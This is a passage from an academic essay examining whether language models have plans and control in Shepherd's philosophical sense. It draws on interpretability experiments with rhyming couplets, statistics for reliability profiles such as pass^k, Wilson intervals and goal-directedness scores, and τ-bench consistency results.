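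Ma and Rui (2026) give a reason to take this worry seriously in *Where's the Plan?*. They studied three families of models and could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, more easily in the larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, although the figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activity at the last word of the first line was effective at changing the rhyme. At the line break, these models seem to carry information about the coming rhyme without using it, and they seem to get the rhyme from the first line instead.

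A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that its features for "habit" mattered only when it wrote the last word, which they call improvisation. The same model sometimes planned when it wrote short programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which the correct code selected with the number 1. A feature for this "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

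Some models therefore meet the guidance requirement on some tasks, at least over a few words. It is a further question whether such a representation sets a goal. Passengers use a timetable to predict when a train will leave, while the driver uses the same timetable to decide when to leave. Similarly, a "rabbit" feature might represent how the line will probably end or how the model is to end it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features they studied seem simply to represent a word, and also appear when the model is not planning. If such a feature is a goal, it must be one because of how the network uses it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature led the model to write words that made "rabbit" a suitable ending, which is what we would expect of a goal.

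It would still be a very thin plan, because the feature represents where the line should end but not how to get there, and Shepherd doubts that representing the goal is enough for a plan. The words leading to that ending, "like a starving", come from other parts of the network. But a person's intention to lift a finger doesn't include any steps either.

It is also doubtful whether the plan belongs to the model itself. People plan ahead for the words they say, as Maar and colleagues note, but a speaker does not usually have a separate intention for each word. We might attribute the preparation to her speech system, much as Shepherd attributes early visual processing to a part of the agent. The "rabbit" feature could similarly be a state of a part of the model.

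### A standing goal left by training

Training might give a model a goal that it keeps from one conversation to the next, such as being helpful or getting programs to pass their tests. Since training shapes the network itself, such a goal would belong to the model more clearly than a user's instruction does. But it is hard to show that the model has a goal rather than a habit. Someone who locks the front door every night may want to keep burglars out, or she may do it without thinking. We could find out by breaking the lock and seeing whether she looks for another way to secure the door.

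Liu and colleagues found that coding agents without a plan fell back on routines they had apparently learned in training. When agents departed from the order in their instructions, the researchers concluded that the agents were choosing an order that worked better for them. But one model, Devstral-small, also tended to follow its usual order when it had no such instructions, so habit would explain its behaviour just as well.

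GPT-5 mini is a better candidate for having a goal. It often skipped reproducing the fault on easy problems and skipped it less often on hard ones. An agent that wanted to repair the software would do the same, because the description of an easy fault often shows where it is. But the model might just have learned one routine for easy problems and another for hard ones. We would learn more by testing it on a kind of problem that did not appear in its training, where its usual routine no longer led to a repair.

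None of this identifies a state inside the network that represents the goal. Hanna and Ameisen explain that such a state would be harder to find than a planned rhyme. Researchers can work backwards from the word "rabbit" because it eventually appears in the text, but a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a larger action, such as refusing a request, and looking for the internal activity that led to it.

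### Whose plan is it?

| Candidate | Goal | Guidance | Ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's instruction | Met | Partly met | Probably failed |
| A written plan | Met | Unclear, and often weak unless software enforces the plan | Unclear |
| A representation of a coming word | Unclear | Met in some models, over a few words | Unclear |
| A standing goal | Unclear | Unclear | Probably met, if there is such a goal |

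Ownership is hard to settle because we have not yet said what the agent is. The agent could be the network, the character the network writes as, or the network together with the software around it.

The "rabbit" feature is a state of the network, but some plans that appear in a model's text belong at most to a character. A model that writes a detective story produces the murderer's plans as well as the detective's, and nobody would conclude from this that the model intends both to commit the murder and to solve it.

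Developers train their models to write as one fairly stable character, usually a helpful assistant. When the assistant writes that it will check a file first, we might attribute the plan to the assistant. A murderer in a story also has plans that shape what comes later in the story, but he never kills a real person, whereas an assistant with the right software does check the file. The assistant's plans therefore matter more in practice, but this doesn't show that there is an assistant who has them, in addition to the network that writes its words.

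Developers can *prefill* a model's reply by inserting words as though the model had written them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually say, correctly, that they did not intend such words. In an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the researchers added an internal representation of the inserted word. The model disowned the word less often when they added the representation before the word appeared, but not when they added it afterwards. What the assistant character says about its intentions therefore depends partly on earlier activity in the network.

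This does not show that the earlier state was an intention. According to the same paper, a model that recognises its own words must in some way estimate how likely it was to produce them. But a writer can recognise a sentence as the sort of thing she would write without having planned to write it.

The obvious way to test a written plan is to replace it with another and see whether the model follows the new one. But a model that ignores the new plan may have noticed the substitution, so the result wouldn't show that it would have ignored a plan of its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models can tell their own earlier output from inserted text more often than chance would predict, though they sometimes rely on superficial cues such as style and formatting.

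If we count the surrounding software as part of the agent, written plans look much more like plan-states. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, a plan that had little effect as text became effective when a program supplied its steps one at a time. But then the program is partly responsible for the plan being followed. Similarly, a tourist on a coach trip visits every sight in the planned order, but we learn little from this about how well she would keep to the plan by herself. For the same reason, a model's test scores can change with the software around it.

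### The dispute over agency

Perhaps none of these systems has a plan of its own, because none of them is an agent. Shepherd's view is compatible with this, since he allows that a system can have control without being an agent, and he doubts that even the best chess computers are agents. Something can do things without being an agent, as hogweed does when it gives people a rash.

He offers no full definition of agency, but he thinks an agent is essentially a system whose structure makes it appropriate to hold it to standards of behaviour, often standards of rationality, at least some of which it can meet. It seems natural to criticise a coding agent that writes a plan and then ignores it, but this does not show that the standards really apply, since we also say that a chess program has blundered.

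Sceptics think language models lack something more basic. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", an automaton that can take part in conversation but has no autonomous agency. They think it can carry out tasks that have a purpose built into their structure, but has no purposes of its own. On this account, the aim of writing a twelve-word sentence comes from the user, and the aim of being helpful presumably from the developer.

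This can't be the whole argument, because people also get many of their aims from others. The journalist who cuts her article at the editor's request does it intentionally. Presumably she makes the aim her own by adopting it for her own reasons, such as keeping her job. A sceptic can say that a model has nothing comparable, but this sceptic is asking for more than Shepherd, whose requirements don't include having one's own reasons.

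van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different threshold. They hold that an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, on a repertoire of behaviour that it can adapt, and on its surroundings. They conclude that the leading language models of the time did not qualify. But they thought that a model might become part of an agent if developers added suitable parts, and they pointed to a design by Park and colleagues from 2023.

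The same design is the main example in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which defends the agency of such systems. Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with characters run by a language model. The software stores each character's observations, beliefs and desires, and uses the model to form a plan of action from them. *AI Wellbeing* argues that this arrangement is familiar, because we ordinarily explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and plans. The paper's claim is about the whole system, not the language model at its core, and to that extent it is compatible with what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say about language models on their own.

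The difference between them is whether the stored text functions as beliefs and desires. Calling a file "desires" does not make its contents desires. If we edited the file to say that a shopkeeper wants to close early, and he still kept the shop open until evening, the file would have failed to guide him. Oota and colleagues found that models often depart from plans in their context, so we can't assume that a stored desire guides a character just because the software includes it in the prompt. But if changing the file reliably changed what the character did, in a way that made sense given the character's other beliefs, it would be hard to say what the file lacked that Shepherd's theory requires.

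A sceptic who says the system has no purposes of its own could still measure how reliably its behaviour matched an instruction or a stored plan, just as an engineer can measure how well a thermostat holds a temperature. She would call the result control without agency. A defender of the system's agency could accept the same measurements and call it the agent's control, provided that both specified which plan they were using and what counted as part of the system.

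## The reliability profile that would show control

To tell why a system succeeds at a plan, we need its reliability profile, the full table of its success rates across kinds of variation. Suppose the plan is an instruction to end a verse on the word "night", and the system is a language model at a fixed temperature. If we ran the model many times with one wording of the instruction, it could succeed often because it ends nearly all its verses on "night", or because we happened to choose a wording that suits it. A single success rate would not distinguish these possibilities.

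### What to vary

| What we change | What this tests | Whose theory needs the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seed | Repeatability | Shepherd |
| The wording of the prompt, or its context | Flexibility | Shepherd |
| The instruction, by removing it | Whether the plan makes a difference | Mele and Moser |
| The target word | Sensitivity | Bishop |
| The text so far, by inserting a wrong word | Recovery | Shepherd |
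| The internal plan | Which causal pathway led to the result | Shepherd, Aguilar |

Changing only the seed is like asking Bill to throw another dart from the same spot. It gives a direct estimate of a success rate, but only for a narrow set of circumstances. We also have to state the temperature, because a low temperature makes almost any model more repeatable, and it may seem odd to credit a model with repeatability that comes from a setting. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that it makes sense to count a feature as part of a model if it stays the same in every test of that model. However, they identify the model with the network alone and treat the sampling method as a background condition.

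Rewording the prompt tests whether the model can carry out the same plan in different conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as two wordings of the same request. The researchers also vary the agent's surroundings, such as the format of dates or the order of fields in its data. For the verse, we might make the request at the end of a long conversation about tax. The new wording must not change the task. If we asked for a last word that means darkness, "dusk" would count as a success, and we would be measuring control over a different plan.

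We get a baseline by asking for the same kind of verse without the instruction about the last word. If just as many verses end on "night", the instruction made no difference, and the model resembles Pavese's lottery player who plans to lose. But a high baseline can hide a real effect. If 88% of the verses end on "night" anyway, even an instruction that always worked could add only 12 percentage points.

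Asking for a different word avoids this problem and is the test Bishop's definition requires. We ask for "stone" or "window" and count how many verses end on the new word. We should include easy and difficult words and measure a baseline for each.

To test recovery, we stop the model partway through its last line and insert a word in place of the one it was about to write. For example, if it has written "The harbour lamps burned through the" and was about to write "night", we insert "dawn" and let it continue. A model that can recover might continue "and on into another night", whereas one that was only completing a familiar phrase might stop at "dawn". Shepherd expects an agent with control to cope with obstacles like this. Rabanser and colleagues run a similar test on agents that use other software, by making that software time out or return errors. A failure to recover can be hard to interpret,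 because models sometimes detect inserted text.

These five tests examine only what the model writes, so they can't settle Shepherd's pathway condition. Suppose a model ends its verses on the right word 90% of the time, by two pathways. In nine runs out of ten, it represents the word early and builds the line towards it, which works 99% of the time. In the tenth, it loses track of the request and picks any word that rhymes, which works 9% of the time. Its overall success-rate is then

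0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%

About one success in a hundred comes from the second pathway, and Shepherd would presumably count that success as deviant. But the verse might look exactly like the others, and the overall rate doesn't show that there are two pathways.

To find out which pathway a model took, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as they did in the experiments with couplets. They could replace an internal representation of "night" with one of "stone" and leave the instruction unchanged. If the model was relying on that representation, the verse should end on "stone", and the words before it should lead up to it.

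Researchers would first have to establish that they had found a representation of the coming word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that whether a pattern of activity represents something depends on the information it carries and its causal role in a particular task. Harding also requires that a representation be able to *mis*represent, but the 2025 paper drops this condition. Putting "stone" in the network after a request for "night" would be one way to produce a misrepresentation.

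### One run, and the best of many

At a temperature of zero, a model that succeeds once on a prompt will succeed every time we repeat it, apart from rounding differences. A 100% success rate over a thousand such runs is no better evidence of control than one success, because nothing has varied between the runs. A deterministic system can still have a great deal of control, but we have to change the prompt, the context or the target to show it.

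A run at temperature zero can also be a poor guide to what the model does when it samples. Suppose the first word of the last line determines whether the verse ends correctly. The network gives the only word that works a probability of 40% and two others 30% each. At temperature zero the model always succeeds, and at temperature 1 it succeeds 40% of the time.

Developers sometimes sample many replies and keep the best one. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

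1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that ends its verse correctly only 4% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one good verse in a hundred attempts. This is Shepherd's case of rare success with the failures hidden. Someone who saw only the best verse would not know that about 96 others had failed.

A program might check the last word of every verse and return one that passes. The model and the program together then have reliable control over the last word, like the thief who has time to try every code. But if a researcher picks a good verse to show people, the reliability comes from the researcher. The model's own success rate is 4% in both cases, and it may have produced the successful verse in the same way as the failed ones.

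We can also ask for the chance that *all* k attempts succeed, which researchers call pass^k. If the attempts are independent, this is p^k. It is a much more demanding measure, and closer to what someone who relies on a model every day wants to know.

### Three invented models

The models and figures in this example are invented. Each model has to write a verse that ends on the word "night".

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
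| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording, new seeds | 90% | 95% | Above 80% |
| Average over twenty wordings | Not tested | 45% | Above 80% |
| No instruction about the last word | 88% | Not tested | 2% |
| A new target word | 3% | Not tested | Above 80% |
| A wrong word inserted midway | Not tested | Not tested | Above 80% |

Model A has a high baseline, which makes it look good at the task. It ends most of its verses on "night" whatever the request, perhaps because it learned from many lullabies. Shepherd's PC still gives it a degree of control of 0.90 for this plan, as long as the plan is among the causes of what it writes. Shepherd accepts a similar result about the man who tries to avoid a double six. Bishop would deny that Model A controls the ending, because asking for "stone" would hardly ever have produced "stone". Mele and Moser would probably agree with Bishop, because they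 measure skill against chance and the instruction raises the model's success rate by only two percentage points.

But the baseline shows only that the *instruction* makes little difference. Model A might still form a plan to end on "night" every time and carry it out well, just as someone who always walks home by the river would do so whether or not you asked her to. Shepherd could then compare Model A to the pianist who can play only one piece. Researchers could test this by suppressing any early representation of "night". If the ending and the words leading up to it changed, the model was probably carrying out a plan that nobody had given it.

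For Model B, PC gives a degree of control of 0.95 across new seeds with one wording, and 0.45 across all twenty wordings. These results are compatible because they concern different sets of circumstances. If the favoured wording is one of the twenty, the other nineteen average about 42%. An average of 45% might mean that most wordings work about half the time, or that nine nearly always work and eleven hardly ever do. Shepherd prefers to keep such rates separate, and this ambiguity is a good reason to do so here, so we should report all twenty rates.

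Suppose Model B wrote a successful verse with its favoured wording. Whether that success was reliable depends on how far we let the wording vary, which is the reference-class problem again. If a company has built the wording into its software, later requests will use it too, and 95% is the relevant figure. If members of the public write their own requests, 45% is more relevant. We can't tell whether the success meets Bishop's definition until someone tries new target words. Mele and Moser require success only when the situation is suitable, so if Model B's baseline is low, they could credit the model with some skill and regard the other wordings as unsuitable situations.

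Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded prompts by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Model B would score a little under half. The ratio is useful for comparing conditions, but it doesn't measure control, since a model that succeeded 20% of the time with every wording would get a perfect score.

Model C passes every test based only on its output. Shepherd would give it a degree of control above 0.8 in each set of circumstances. Bishop would find that the ending depends on the instruction's content, and Mele and Moser would find that the model succeeds far more often than it would by chance. Pavese and Beddor would also ask whether it knows a way of ending a verse on a given word. Its steady success rules out the kind of luck that opened Sam's lock, but not the possibility that it acquired its method by accident.

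We still don't know which pathway Model C takes. Perhaps the request makes its writing break down, and the broken text always ends by repeating the word the user named. The model would then succeed with any target, any seed and most wordings. If the plan were simply to end on the named word, Shepherd would have to accept these endings as non-deviant, since he accepts the angel's fall. But a plan for a verse normally includes writing something that makes sense, and a breakdown would fail that part. We should therefore score the sense and metre of the verse as well as its last word.

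### How many runs?

A success-rate of 90% can describe very different patterns. If every run succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability of eight successes in a row is

0.9^8 = 0.43

Now suppose nine prompts in ten always work and one never does. The average success rate is still 90%. But if we choose one prompt at random and run it eight times, the probability of eight successes is 0.90, because we fail only if we choose the bad prompt. If we chose a new prompt at random for each run, the probability would go back to 0.43.

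Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents that fail predictably on certain tasks and agents that fail at random. Their measure of consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success-rate on a task. The model that succeeds on 90% of runs with every prompt scores 0.8² = 0.64. The model with nine good prompts and one bad one scores 1, because it always does the same thing with a given prompt. A model that always failed would also score 1, so consistency is valuable only when we know what the model is consistent at.

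They also measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time it attempts a task. Such consistency is useful to someone who has to audit the agent's work, but Shepherd does not require it. An agent can have several reliable pathways to a goal and use a different one each time. Different pathways inside the network may also produce the same visible steps in two runs.

Any success-rate that we measure is an estimate, and a small number of runs gives a rough one. If a model succeeds in x of n independent runs, so that its measured rate is p = x/n, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate is

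(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The method is designed so that, over many such tests, about 95% of the intervals it produces will contain the true rate.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 successes in 20 runs | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 190 successes in 200 runs | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

A simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit for 19 successes in 20 runs at 1.05, which is impossible for a success rate. If Model B's 95% came from 20 runs, its true rate with that wording could easily be lower than Model A's 90%.

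How the tester found Model B's favoured wording matters even more. Suppose the model's true success rate is 80% with each of twenty wordings, and the tester runs each one twenty times. The chance that at least one wording scores 19 or better is about 76%. A tester who reported only the best wording would therefore probably announce a success rate of 95% or more, though no wording was better than any other. This is the best-of-many problem again, applied to prompts instead of replies. The tester can correct for it by running the chosen wording again with fresh seeds and reporting only the new result.

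Detecting a small difference takes many runs. Suppose we give Model A 200 independent runs with the instruction and 200 without it, and get rates of 90% and 88%. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so we couldn't tell whether the instruction had any effect. We would need about 1,900 runs of each kind to bring the margin down to two points. Model C's rates of 80% and 2% are so far apart that twenty runs of each kind would be enough to show that the instruction matters.

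All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a prompt are not. If a wording confuses the model on one seed, it will probably confuse it on others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two runs on the same prompt are no more alike than two runs on different prompts, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m runs on each prompt and n runs in total, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

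n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 prompts with 10 seeds each and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent runs is 200 / 5.5, or about 36. The interval for a measured rate of 95% then runs from about 0.83 to 0.99, much wider than the table suggests for 200 runs. Adding more seeds hardly helps, because even an unlimited number on these 20 prompts would be equivalent to only 40 independent runs. Two hundred unrelated prompts with one seed each would provide the full 200. At temperature zero, ρ is 1 and the extra seeds add nothing.

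Miller set out the statistics for this kind of test in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's finding that accounting for repeated runs of the same item can more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. In the 20-prompt example, it is 2.3 times as large. *evalci* also says that most evaluations have reported a score without any margin of error. This makes a single score look too precise, and in a reliability profile it can also make chance differences between conditions look real.

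### How reliable is reliable enough?

Shepherd requires a "sufficiently normal" result and a pathway that works often enough, but he gives no numbers. PC doesn't need them because it treats control as a matter of degree. We need a threshold to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model intentionally ended a verse on "night", or whether we can rely on it to do so again.

The easiest threshold to defend is doing better than the baseline, which is close to Mele and Moser's test for having some skill. For Model C, 10% would already be five times the baseline. But this threshold is too low for Shepherd's pathway condition, because a trembling hand that hits a glass 5% of the time does better than a hand that stays still.

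We could instead compare the model with others that attempt the same task. By this standard Pujols was an outstanding hitter, although he failed more often than not. This suits difficult tasks, where nobody succeeds very often. The disadvantage is that the standard depends on how good the other models are. If they all improved next year, Model C's 80% might look poor, although Model C and its verses would be unchanged. Other models' performance may affect whether we can call a model skilled, but it would be strange if it affected whether the model controlled the last word of a verse.

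Engineers usually set reliability thresholds by what is at stake. Rabanser and colleagues mention a safety equipment standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, and an American aviation target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. A task with many steps also needs a higher success rate at each step. A model that gets each verse right 90% of the time would get all the verses of an eight-verse poem right only 43% of the time.

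These standards are useful for deciding whether to rely on something, but they are a poor test of whether it has control. A surgeon who succeeds in 90% of very difficult operations may have superb control over her hands, while a lift that arrives safely 90% of the time should be shut down. Harding and Sharadin point out that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, since we may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model produces hate speech. But if the model produced hate speech by a fluke, it is dangerous even though it did not control what it wrote.

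The most promising approach for Shepherd's purposes is to look at how close the failures come, which worked for Bill's darts. A verse's last word either is "night" or isn't, but we can still score how close its content comes, on several levels. We might count verses that end on the exact word, those that end on a near miss such as "midnight", and those that at least keep their rhyme and metre. If a model usually reaches the second level and sometimes the first, its successes are within its normal range, but they probably aren't if its other attempts turn into recipes or computer code.

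None of this yields a single number for "sufficient". A tester can choose a threshold that suits the question, state it before the runs begin, and publish the separate success rates so that someone with a different question can apply a different threshold. Choosing the threshold after the runs would make it too easy to pick one that gives the expected verdict.

### Succeeding when the model tries

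Harding and Sharadin's account is meant to explain what people mean when they say that a model has a capability, whether or not the model is an agent. Roughly, they mean that the model would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompting method and a way of sampling, under which the model reliably succeeds across many examples of the task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

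They need the clause about trying because a model can give the right answer while doing something else. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57 without adding the numbers. In their other example, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to choose 57. They also describe a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could in principle produce any text that a language model produces, but it has hardly any capabilities.

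One proposed test of whether an output is directed at a task is to change the input in two ways. The output should change when the task changes, such as when 23 is replaced with 24, and stay the same when only the wording changes, such as when "+" is replaced with "plus". A model that always outputs 57 fails the first part of the test, and a model that picks a random number will probably fail the second.

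Researchers already run tests like these. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied a model called BERT that seemed good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that three simple rules could largely explain its success. One was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples in which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse. Its original high success rate didn't come from the capability the test was supposed to measure.

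The test for trying, when applied to the verses, varies both the target word and the wording of the prompt. We have to compare only the last words, since a model that samples its output will seldom write the same verse twice. Model A fails because changing the named word hardly changes the ending. Model C passes. Model B is harder to judge. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success in only *some* set of background conditions, and they count the prompting method as one of those conditions, so 95% success with one wording could be enough. But their test for trying also requires the ending to stay the same when the wording changes in irrelevant ways, and Model B's ending often changes.

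They allow for other tests of trying, so this needn't be a contradiction, but it does show how capability differs from control. A capability in their sense depends on how well the model does in its best conditions, provided it is trying. They think this makes comparisons between models fairer, because a prompt that helps one may hinder another. Shepherd's measure would also include the conditions in which the model does badly, if they belong to the set we are interested in.

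Their account also offers a sensible way to treat refusals. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model less likely to try, with little effect on what it could do if it tried. They therefore discard outputs that were not attempts when they evaluate a capability. Shepherd can do the same, because PC counts only circumstances in which the plan-state helps to cause the behaviour, and a model that refuses to write a verse presumably doesn't have the plan.

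Discarding runs is risky, though. Suppose a model succeeds in 100 of 200 runs, and the tester wrongly classifies 80 of the 100 failures as runs in which it wasn't trying. Its measured success rate would rise from 50% to 83%. Harding and Sharadin recommend choosing the test for trying in advance and warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of examples. Testers should also report how many runs they discarded.

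They accept that researchers can't always tell from behaviour alone what an output was directed at, and may have to intervene on a model's internal representations. If so, a high success rate, even with the right pattern of sensitivity, is evidence of trying but isn't the same as trying.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, without searching for an internal plan. The measure draws on Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing mental states to a system when doing so is useful for predicting what it does. Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed a method, in 2018, for estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

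MacDermott and colleagues start with a causal model that contains a decision and a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the supposed goal. They then construct predictions for systems that pursue the goal with different levels of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing option d in situation s is

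π(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the option and the sum runs over all the options. This has the same form as the formula for sampling tokens, with β in place of 1/T. When β is 0, the system chooses at random, and as β increases, it chooses the best option more and more often. The score is the average of

log π(d | s) − log(1/N)

over what the system actually does, using the value of β that predicts it best. N is the number of options, so the score measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random choice does.

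In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss has −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

To apply this to a simplified version of the verses, suppose the user names "night" half the time and "stone" half the time, and the model always ends on one of these words. A model that ends on the named word 80% of the time scores 0.19, like the mouse. A model that always ends on "night" scores 0, even though it never fails when the user asks for "night". It matches the request half the time, so the supposed goal predicts its endings no better than a coin toss. The measure therefore detects the weakness in Model A that Shepherd's success-rate does not detect.

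It also distinguishes Mike from Nash. If Mike's decision is how to throw the dice, every option gives him the same chance of winning, so his score is 0. If his decision is whether to throw at all, his score is positive. So we have to say what the alternatives are, as with the device that kills its victim.

But goal-directedness is not the same as control. A model that always ended on the word the user did *not* name would score 0.69, the same as one that always succeeded. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how likely a system's performance is to be accidental, and failing every time is unlikely to be an accident. They note that a minus sign could mark such cases. The maximum score also grows with the number of options, from 0.69 for two possible last words to 6.9 for a thousand, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. The measure also defines chance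 as every option being equally likely, but the useful baseline for a language model is usually what it writes without the instruction.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally to formal measures of this kind. It argues that the ambiguities in the concept of a goal are not easy to resolve, and that a working measure would have to rely on simulations of social practices. The verses illustrate part of the difficulty. "End on the word the user named" and "repeat the word in quotation marks" predict the same endings as long as every prompt puts the named word in quotation marks. A tester could separate them by putting a different word in quotation marks, but there will always be other possible goals that nobody has thought to test.

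A model that breaks down and ends by repeating the named word would get the same score as one that represented the word early and wrote towards it, because the score depends only on which word comes last. Scoring the verses against a different goal might distinguish the two models if their verses differed in some other way. If the verses were equally good, only an intervention inside the network could show that different pathways produced them.

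## What tests of current AI systems show

### Running the same task again

Researchers often use τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, to test whether an AI agent can repeat a success. One language model plays the customer, and the model under test plays the company's agent, which can look up and change database records but must follow the company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

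Rabanser and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They also used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They set the temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it.

Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences can change a token, and because an agent takes many steps, one different token can change everything it does afterwards. The simulated customer and the live web may also respond differently each time. These runs therefore vary both the agent's own noise and, slightly, its surroundings, and we can't separate the two effects.

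Princeton, the team's university, publishes scores for each model. Its pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover models from March 2024, December 2025 and April 2026. The paper describes five runs of each task, but these scores are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no number of successes in 130 runs would give that figure. With three runs, a task with mixed results has an outcome consistency of 1/9 and any other task has 1, so we can work out roughly how the tasks divided between the two.

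| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks that always succeeded | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks that always failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The three models have similar consistency scores, but Claude 3 Haiku gets its score mostly by failing the same tasks every time. For Shepherd, the important difference is in the column of tasks that always succeeded. GPT-5.5 has a high success rate on about 18 plans, while Claude 3 Haiku has a high success rate on at most three. With only 26 tasks, the difference between five mixed results and seven could be due to chance. The scale also overstates consistency when there are so few runs, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.33 on average,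 although its true consistency is 0.

The results are worse on GAIA, where the agent has more ways to go wrong. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, a score that combines consistency of outcomes, steps and cost. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists averages over both sets of tasks, and the entry that matches GPT-5.5 implies an outcome consistency of about 0.59 on GAIA. If that figure is right, the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for roughly half of the questions.

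Google's models vary less between the two sets of tasks. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash has an overall consistency of 0.78 on the airline tasks and 0.75 on GAIA. It is less consistent than GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks but more consistent on GAIA, just as one of Bill and Torrey might play better when both are tired and the other when both are nervous.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They also find that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more between runs because they can attempt a task in more ways. Shepherd would accept this variety if all of those ways were reliable, but some of them fail.

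Agents are also more consistent in the kinds of action they choose than in the order they take them. GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.82 for consistency in their order. Varying the order counts against an agent's control only if its plan specifies the order. For example, a booking agent may be required to check the customer's identity before the fare, but it can look up two flights in either order.

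These are the best results available here on repeatability, but they are weak evidence of how a model behaves at the temperatures people ordinarily use. The researchers warn that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

### Changing the wording

In early tests reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points. The effect persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

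Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined two common scoring shortcuts. One compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, without letting it write an answer. The other searches the model's reply for a fixed form of words, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. The researchers tested seven models with 12 wordings on six sets of questions, and compared these shortcuts with using a second language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

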